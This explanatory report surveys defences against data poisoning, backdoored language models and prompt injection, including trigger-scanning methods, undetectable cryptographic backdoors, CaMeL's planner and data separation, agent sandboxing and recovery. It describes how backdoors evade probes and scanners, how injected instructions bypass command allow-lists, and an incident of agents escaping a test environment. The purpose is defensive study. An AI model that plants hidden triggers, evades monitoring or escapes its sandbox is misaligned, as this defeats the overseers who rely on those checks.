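Poisoned examples that look normal to a person can stand out in a network's internal representations. If an attacker labels training images of stickered stop signs as "speed limit", the network learns to associate that label with both the sticker and the features of real speed limit signs. Its representations of images with that label then tend to form two groups. Two methods from 2018 look for the smaller group to find the poisoned examples.

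Activation clustering divides the representations for each label into two clusters. A small, well-separated cluster suggests poison, because clean images tend to split more evenly. The other method, spectral signatures, ranks the images:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record its representation of every training image.
2. For each label, find the direction in which the representations vary most.
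3. Score each image by its distance from the average in that direction.
4. Discard the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

The method works because poison adds variation in one direction. Suppose the clean representations have a variance of 1 in every direction and the poisoned ones lie a distance *d* away. If *p* is the poisoned share, the variance in the direction of the poison is

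1 + *p*(1 − *p*)*d*²

With *d* = 10 and 5% poison, the variance is 5.75, so this direction stands out. With 0.01% poison, the variance is only 1.01, and ordinary differences between directions would hide it. In the largest gibberish experiment, poison made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Pretraining text also has no labels for grouping the documents.

Developers can weaken some attacks by changing the training settings, even if they haven't found the poisoned data. Developers often compute the fine-tuning loss only on the answers. Sun and colleagues found that their attack succeeded much less often when they also computed the loss on the instructions.

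### A vote among separately trained models

Developers can also limit how much influence any one example has. Deep partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, splits the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on every answer. The content of each example determines which part it goes into, so adding a poisoned example affects only one model.

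Suppose 1,000 models vote on an image, with 700 choosing "stop sign", 200 choosing "speed limit" and the rest choosing other labels. At worst, each poisoned example moves one vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit". After 249 such changes, "stop sign" still wins by 451 votes to 449, and a 250th would produce a tie. Up to 249 poisoned examples therefore cannot change this answer, whatever they contain.

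This certified defence assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a model. Real attacks usually need more than one. If an attacker spread 250 poisoned examples randomly among the 1,000 parts, about 97% of the parts would receive at most one, which would often be too few to teach a backdoor.

The method is practical for small classifiers but needs too much data and computation for large language models. If a developer divided 10 trillion tokens among 1,000 models, each would get 10 billion, which is enough for only 500 million parameters by the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Training 1,000 large models properly would take about 1,000 times as much text and computation as training one. The operator would also have to run all 1,000 models for every word of an answer, and their votes would often be split because many different words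 could come next.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Someone who has only the finished model can try to work out its trigger. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give almost any image a particular label. It repeats the search for every label and compares the patch sizes. If most labels need a patch of about 200 pixels but "speed limit" needs only 10, the model probably has a backdoor that produces that label.

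This approach does not transfer easily to language models, which can produce any text instead of choosing from a short list of labels. There are also too many possible triggers to test them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by exploiting the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. Their scanner needs the model's weights but no training data:

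1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and collect its output under 510 different sampling settings. Some of the output repeats training examples, including poisoned ones.
2. Find pieces of text that recur in the output.
3. Put each piece in front of ordinary questions and look for three signs of a trigger: the model processes it almost separately from the question, the output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one.
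4. Test whether any of the ten best candidates clearly changes the model's behaviour.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models trained to repeat a hateful phrase (88%) and five of the six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms, but with only 13 clean models tested, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

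The scanner often worked without recovering the exact trigger, because parts of the trigger also activated the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated it about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model not to respond to partial triggers.

The scanner can find candidates without being given the trigger or the hidden behaviour, but the last step used a different measure for each kind of backdoor. To recognise insecure code, for example, the researchers used a program that counts security flaws. Someone scanning an unknown model would need a measure that detects whatever the backdoor does.

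The method also focuses on fixed phrases planted by fine-tuning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the method's starting assumption on a backdoor triggered by obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This is evidence against relying on simple sampling, but the test used only short outputs and one sampling setting, and it did not evaluate the full scanner.

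### What ToxScreen found

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied a defender who has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. They built about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made models answer harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, write negatively about everything, or write negatively about one person.

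The best method tried about 24,000 tokens, adding each to about 150 prompts and ranking them by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate in the position used during training. The test therefore measured how well the method recognises a trigger it has been given, which is easier than finding one. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered the trigger and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

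Hughes and colleagues give no overall false-alarm rate, but false candidates were a serious problem in some models. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B, half of the non-trigger tokens made the model answer at least 53% of harmful requests. On a version of Qwen3 4B, 97% of random tokens changed the safety label, so the trigger's top ranking meant little. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how strongly the prompt and the weights jointly affected the model's internal signal for a behaviour such as refusal. Planted triggers generally weakened this joint effect more than jailbreaks did. Adding this test removed most false candidates and kept nearly all the triggers.

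Backdoored models also scored up to 10% higher or lower than matching clean models on a test of truthfulness. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such differences as a warning sign, but the defender they describe has no matching clean model to compare against.

### Triggers without a fixed phrase

Triggers defined by meaning can be easier or harder to find than fixed phrases. Hughes and colleagues trained a model with a backdoor that responded to several ways of referring to Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it in up to 97% of tests. A defender could therefore have found the backdoor without guessing that Biden was the intended trigger.

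Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct backdoor triggers, such as a statement that the year is 2028, assuming the defender already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with deliberately simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The task-activated poison used by Sun and colleagues is even harder to find this way because it has no separate trigger to reconstruct.

Researchers are also trying to recover backdoor triggers from the model itself. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for tokens whose handling changed unusually during fine-tuning. When simulated attackers pushed this signal into deeper layers, the original method recovered 8 of 12 triggers and an improved version recovered all 12. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

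### Probes of internal activity

A defender who cannot find a trigger may still be able to notice when someone uses it. One tool for this is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity and raises an alarm if the result passes a threshold. Researchers can set the weights without knowing the trigger by comparing the model's activity in contrasting situations, such as answering yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous.

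*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes scored above 99% on models with known backdoors. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random triggered input above a random ordinary one. The paper cautions that the result may not hold for other model families or for backdoors trained to evade a known probe. A probe also detects a backdoor only when the backdoor activates, so finding nothing before deployment does not show that the model is clean.

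Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to keep their internal activity on ordinary prompts close to that of the original model. Backdoors for negative writing still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one model that the training ruined. But backdoors for harmful requests worked only about 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% for ordinary backdoors. The study did not test whether these backdoors escaped detection.

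An internal feature that reveals a backdoor's trigger may not control how the model responds to it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language-switching backdoors in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but changing those features did not always change the output. Switching off some other features did suppress the backdoor.

### Pruning and retraining

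If the developers find the poisoned data, they can delete it and retrain the model from scratch. This is reliable if they find all of it, but it requires repeating the entire training run. Most removal methods are meant to repair the existing model instead.

Fine-pruning, a method from 2018, removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs and then trains the remaining network briefly on clean data. This can remove a backdoor because some backdoors use neurons that are rarely active on clean inputs, as Gu and colleagues found in their traffic sign detector. An attacker who expects pruning can try to make the backdoor use the same neurons as the normal task.

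Pruning gave mixed results on the language models in *ToxScreen*. Removing half of the attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the text, cut the success rate of backdoors for harmful requests from about 21% to 10%, but it also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Removing 90% of a model's components or weights reduced its general knowledge score to the level of guessing, while the success rate of backdoors for negative writing rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%.

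Further training on clean data can leave a backdoor in place, as the earlier experiments showed, and training against the wrong examples can make it harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that adversarial training had this effect in *Sleeper Agents*. A newer method, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave normally despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. Developers still have to know which behaviour to provoke.

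### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these detection methods miss some backdoors, but that alone does not rule out a better method that would catch every one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no efficient method can do so if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Their attacker is a company that trains a model for a customer, such as a bank that wants a classifier for loan applications. "Efficient" means that the computing time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. The proof covers three constructions:

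| Where the attacker hides the backdoor | What the tester may examine | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A digital signature check | Only inputs and outputs | Any classifier | Some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse |
| Random weights with cosine units | All weights and training data | One hidden layer | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random weights with units that replace negative numbers by zero | All weights and training data | One hidden layer | A problem called planted clique is hard |

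A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. In the first construction, the attacker adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier outputs the answer the attacker chose.

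Any input on which this classifier and the original disagree must contain a valid signature. To find one, a tester would have to forge a signature without the secret key, which the first assumption makes infeasible. A tester who could read the weights might still spot the signature check and remove it.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read the weights. Each unit in the hidden layer computes

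cos(2π(*g* · *x* + *b*))

Here *x* is the input, and *g* and *b* are random numbers that stay fixed while the last layer is trained. The attacker chooses a secret key *k* and draws weights *g* that look random but make *g* · *k* almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers. Adding *k* to any input then shifts each cosine by about half a cycle and reverses its sign. The weighted sum of the units changes sign too, so the classifier gives the opposite answer.

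The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so the training data and algorithm can be exactly what the customer ordered. An efficient test that distinguished the backdoored weights from normal ones would also solve lattice problems whose difficulty protects modern encryption. If those problems are as hard as assumed, no efficient test, including spectral signatures, can detect this backdoor.

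Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a supplier can rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but its weights no longer change under ordinary gradient training. A backdoor in such a network would survive retraining, although a customer might become suspicious when training changed nothing.

The proofs show only that some backdoors are undetectable. The constructions that withstand full inspection use networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than a language model. They also require the attacker to control the developer's random numbers, which someone who only publishes poisoned web pages does not. In the cosine construction, anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

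### Can poisoned data plant such a backdoor?

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker limited to labelling training examples cannot hide a trigger rule behind this kind of cryptographic difficulty. The backdoor works only if training teaches the model to tell triggers from other inputs, so the rule must be efficiently learnable from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could therefore run the same training and learn the rule too.

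Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was large enough. With 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Both the backdoored models and the defender's models did no better than guessing on new lists, so the backdoor was hard to reconstruct but also useless to the attacker.

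The result does not help a defender who has no examples of the trigger, and defenders usually have none before an attack. It also does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has computed to carry the secret, because the secret can then enter training through the inputs as well as the labels.

### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A customer can prevent some undetectable backdoors by supplying the random numbers used in training and requiring a mathematical proof that the supplier trained the model as agreed. Producing this proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, and the proof offers less protection when the supplier chooses the training method.

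The customer can also change how they use the model. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a form of randomised smoothing, which works if the attacker's change to the input is much smaller than the added noise. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

Smoothing has a further weakness, described in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024). It checks only inputs close to the original, and a malicious supplier can corrupt the model's answers to all of those inputs. The paper's method instead sends the model random inputs that are related to the original but need not be near it, then combines the answers.

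Suppose the correct answer is a weighted sum of the input's features. The answer for an input *x* equals the answer for a random input *a* plus the answer for *x* − *a*. The customer's software queries the model on *a* and *x* − *a*, but never on *x*, where the attacker may have planted a wrong answer. If the model is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs and both queries look like ordinary inputs, the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2%. The software repeats this with many values of *a* and takes the median result. The full method also handles small errors in the model's other answers and chooses the queries so that each looks ordinary.

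Goldwasser and colleagues proved that methods of this kind work when the correct answers closely follow a weighted sum, a polynomial or certain simple yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees. The guarantee depends on the task, so it holds even if the supplier designed the model to deceive. But nobody has shown that answering questions or writing code has the structure these methods need. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems.

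## How can an organisation limit the damage from a compromised model?

Operators who cannot rule out a hidden backdoor can still limit what the model can do. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume an attacker can hijack any model that reads untrusted material. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the model as an unreliable part of a larger system. Security then depends on the software around the model, which enforces the same limits whether the model is working normally, misreading an input or responding to a backdoor trigger.

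### Five limits on a coding agent

Consider an agent that fixes bugs in a company's software. It reads problem reports that anyone can submit, edits the code, runs the tests and proposes a change for the developers to accept. An attacker might hijack it through a problem report, as in the Cline case, or through a backdoor from training. The company can limit the agent in five ways:

- Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its job requires. This agent can read one code repository and write to a separate copy, but it has no credentials for publishing software.
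- Isolated execution means running the agent's commands in a closed environment, which the company deletes after each task.
- A list of permitted actions tells the surrounding software which commands to carry out. It refuses all others.
- Limits on outgoing data let the agent contact only a few approved addresses.
- Human confirmation means that a developer must approve certain actions, such as adding the agent's change to the product.

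Each measure stops some attacks and lets others through:

| Measure | Attack it stops | Attack it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Stealing the credentials for publishing software | Misusing the permissions the agent does have |
| Isolated execution | Installing a lasting program on a developer's machine | Hiding a flaw in the code the agent hands back |
| Permitted actions | Running a download command directly | Hiding the command in a test file, then running the tests |
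| Limits on outgoing data | Sending source code to the attacker's server | Posting it publicly on an approved site |
| Human confirmation | Making a change that looks wrong to the developer | Making a subtle change, or one that nobody reads |

The measures work best together. Suppose a backdoored model outputs a command to download and run the attacker's script. The command isn't on the list of allowed commands, so the software doesn't run it. The model might then put the same command in a test file, because the agent may edit and run tests. The command then runs, but inside the closed environment, where the limit on outgoing connections blocks the download.

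These technical limits don't stop the agent from writing insecure code, because writing code is its job. So the developers have to review and test its changes as they would a stranger's.

Isolation also varies in strength. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) lists containers, small virtual machines and a sandbox called gVisor among the tools in use. An ordinary container shares the core of the host's operating system, whereas a virtual machine runs its own, so a flaw in the host's core may let a program escape from a container. Even strong isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026. An escaped agent does less harm if it has no useful credentials.

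### Approvals that nobody reads

Human confirmation is easy to add, but an organisation can easily ask for it too often. Suppose the coding agent asks for approval 60 times a day and an attack occurs once in 20 working days. The developer would have to spot one malicious request among 1,200. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, warns that people who face constant requests may start approving everything. He notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

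Asking for approval less often helps. If the agent needs approval only to change the product or contact a new address, it might ask twice a day, which makes the malicious request one in 40. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) proposes sorting access into tiers by risk, so that routine actions face fewer checks. Each request also has to show exactly what will happen, because a developer who sees only "Send report?" cannot notice that the recipient is wrong.

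### Keeping instructions apart from data

A stricter approach is to restrict an agent once it has read something an attacker could have written, so that this input cannot trigger any consequential action. Willison quotes this rule from a 2025 paper on design patterns. The rule would make the bug-fixing agent useless if it applied to the whole agent, because every task begins with a public report.

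CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides the work between two models so that the one making the plan never reads the untrusted material. The name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

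1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document, and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from the notes, the interpreter gives them to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns only a value, such as an email address.
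4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A value worked out from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each action, a policy checks the tags and allows or refuses the action. The system can also ask the user.

If an attacker has hidden an instruction in the notes to forward the user's whole mailbox, the attack fails because the quarantined model cannot forward anything and the instruction never reaches the privileged model.

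The attacker could instead replace Bob's address with their own. The program would then run as planned but send the document to the attacker. Willison acknowledges that the two-model design he proposed in 2023 did not prevent this. CaMeL's tags are meant to prevent it by recording that the address came from the notes, so a policy can require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything to it.

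### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with 35 attack goals. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while solving a comparable number of tasks. Later tests also found that it stopped nearly all the attacks, but they showed a larger drop in the number of tasks solved.

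In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with and without its policy checks. They also tried nine attacks on each task. Some attacked runs did not finish, so the last column includes only those that did.

| Model | Policy checks | Ordinary runs solved | Attacked runs in which the attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
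| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |

With the checks off, only five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs. Turning the checks on stopped every attack but cut the number of solved tasks by almost half. The policies forbid the agent from acting on untrusted material, but many tasks require it, such as paying a bill described in a file. A product could ask the user for approval instead of refusing, but users would then get more approval requests.

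The checks are probably more valuable than the small number of attacks they stopped suggests. In about two thirds of the task-and-attack pairs, the attack needed an action that would never appear in the plan for the user's task, so separating the models was generally enough to defeat it. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would focus on changing values that only the policies protect, such as Bob's address.

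Even without policy checks, CaMeL reduces the share of tasks that agents complete, because the privileged model must fix its plan before any model has read the data. If an email then shows that the task needs an extra step, the program cannot add it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 tasks in industrial asset management, with several agents working together. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so the loss may shrink as models get better at planning.

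The same study adapted the AgentDojo benchmark for groups of agents. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and every attack that still succeeded exploited the handover of work from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent put the summary, including an instruction planted in the database, into its request to a second agent. The second agent trusted the whole request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing data between agents separately from instructions, after which no attack in the benchmark succeeded. But one model, GPT-5.5, had resisted every attack without CaMeL, which suggests the benchmark's attacks are not very hard to resist.

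Agents that operate a computer screen are harder to protect, because their next step depends on what appears on it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possibilities. Their plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The approach kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still choose among the prepared branches, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice that the plan expects the agent to click.

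Some of the overhead comes from discovering problems late. An agent might spend an hour investigating a security alert before a policy blocks the last step because nobody approved it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before it runs against certain rules, such as one requiring the agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer. If the plan breaks a rule, the planner receives an example of the violation and can try again.

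CaMeL has other limits, including gaps that Garby and colleagues found in how its interpreter tags values. If a secret determines whether a step runs, skipping the step also reveals something about the secret, but CaMeL tags only the values changed by steps that run. A program could exploit this to reveal whether an account balance exceeds a certain amount.

Tags cannot help when the user tells an agent to act on content that an attacker controls. If a user asks an agent to make whatever payment a file specifies, and an attacker has rewritten the file, the agent does what the user asked by making the attacker's payment. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes a related problem, in which false data that contains no instructions distorts the agent's judgement.

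### When the planning model is the compromised one

CaMeL protects the planning model from untrusted text, but a backdoor is already inside the model. If the trigger appears in the user's own request, the planner could write the attacker's action into the program. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that policies might still block this action, but in their version of the tags, any value the planner writes itself counts as trusted. An attacker's address that the model had memorised in training would therefore be treated as more trustworthy than one it found in an email.

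Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, start from the harsher assumption that the attacker controls the model and the program that runs it. Suppose an agent has to send an invoice to a manager for approval:

1. A trusted gateway stores the invoice and gives the model only a reference number and a short summary.
2. The model proposes sending that reference number to the manager.
3. A policy engine checks the complete request, including the recipient, and approves exactly that request.
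4. A separate program confirms that nothing has changed, retrieves the invoice and sends it. Only this program can send email.

If the model changes the recipient after step 3, the approval no longer matches and the email does not go out. In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, this design cut the attack success rate from 31.48% to 0.64%, but the share of ordinary tasks solved also fell, from 70.10% to 60.82%. These attacks were prompt injections, so the figures do not measure protection against a backdoor. The design also depends on how specific the policy is. If the policy allows the agent to send invoices to any supplier, a compromised model can still choose the wrong one.

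### Machines that do not rely on the model alone

Robots and vehicles need limits that work when the model misreads the scene. In the *CHAI* experiments, a sign made a model output a command to drive into an obstacle. A distance sensor connected directly to the brakes could stop the car regardless of the model's output. In the drone experiment, a laser that measured the flatness of each roof could have ruled out the one covered in debris.

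A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose a sticker fools a camera 50% of the time and a second sensor would give the same false reading 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, they occur together 5% of the time. But if the second sensor is another camera using the same network, the sticker will often fool both, and the errors could occur together close to 50% of the time.

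Feeding several kinds of data into one model does not automatically provide this protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that training such a model only on clean data does not seem to make it more robust, and that an attack on one kind of input can still compromise the whole model. Simple software that compares separate readings is less exposed to this problem.

Plausibility checks compare a reading with what is physically possible or likely. If a car's camera reads a 5 km/h limit on a motorway where the map gives 120, the car can treat the sign as doubtful. An attacker could get around this check with a more believable number, such as 80. Genuine roadworks signs also differ from maps, so a very strict check would make the car ignore real limits.

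When the readings conflict, the machine needs a safe fallback state. A car might slow down and pull over, and a drone might land at a place its operator has already surveyed. Switching off is not always safe. A car that stops in a motorway lane is dangerous, and the uncontrolled shutdown of the German blast furnace was itself the harmful event. Attackers can also trigger a fallback, for example by using a false sign to make a car stop, so the fallback limits the danger but lets them interrupt the service.

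### Recovery after an incident

An organisation can recover only if it prepared beforehand. It needs earlier versions of its models, data and agent memories, and logs that the agent cannot alter. The logs should record which model version handled each request, what it read and what actions it took. After an attack, the organisation can then work through these steps:

1. Stop the agent and cancel every credential it could reach. Cline's developers missed one.
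2. Use the logs to find when the hostile material arrived and what the system did afterwards.
3. Restore the model, data and memory from before that date.
4. Remove the poisoned data and retrain if necessary.

Digital signatures help with the third step by showing that a stored file is the version its publisher signed, though the file could have been poisoned before it was signed.

Restoring an agent's memory to an earlier state can erase useful records, but deleting only the planted record can leave copies behind, as in *MemoryDojo*. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) argues that designers should plan for recovery whenever an attack could reach memory or data that several agents share.

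How much training a developer must repeat depends on when poisoned data first appeared in it. Suppose a developer saved a copy of the model after each tenth of training and logged the order of the data. If the first poisoned document appeared 65% of the way through, the developer can return to the copy saved at 60% and repeat the last 40% without the poisoned data. If the poison was spread through the whole dataset, every saved copy was trained on some of it. Continuing to train the existing model on clean data would take less computation, but backdoors have survived such training. A company that rents its model from a supplier cannot retrain it, so it needs another version or supplier to switch to.

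### Legal duties and official guidance

The EU AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15(5), as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, so it covers recovery as well as prevention. But it requires these measures only "where appropriate" and sets no maximum attack success rate. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and point out that the law's terms don't match those used in machine-learning research.

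The EU has postponed the article's start date. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which concerns products that other EU safety laws already cover. A coding agent or email assistant usually falls into neither group.

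American guidance on these attacks is mostly voluntary. In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners published *AI Data Security*. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The guidance covers data supply, deliberate poisoning and drift, the gradual change of data over time, according to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*. CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025) lists recommendations that include digitally signing trusted revisions, recording where data came from and using trusted computing infrastructure.

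These recommendations protect data better than they protect a working agent. Signing a dataset, for example, does not protect an agent from malicious instructions in an email it reads later. For agents, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is more useful. It suggests using several models with different permissions, or letting a model reach untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces. NIST's advice is also voluntary.
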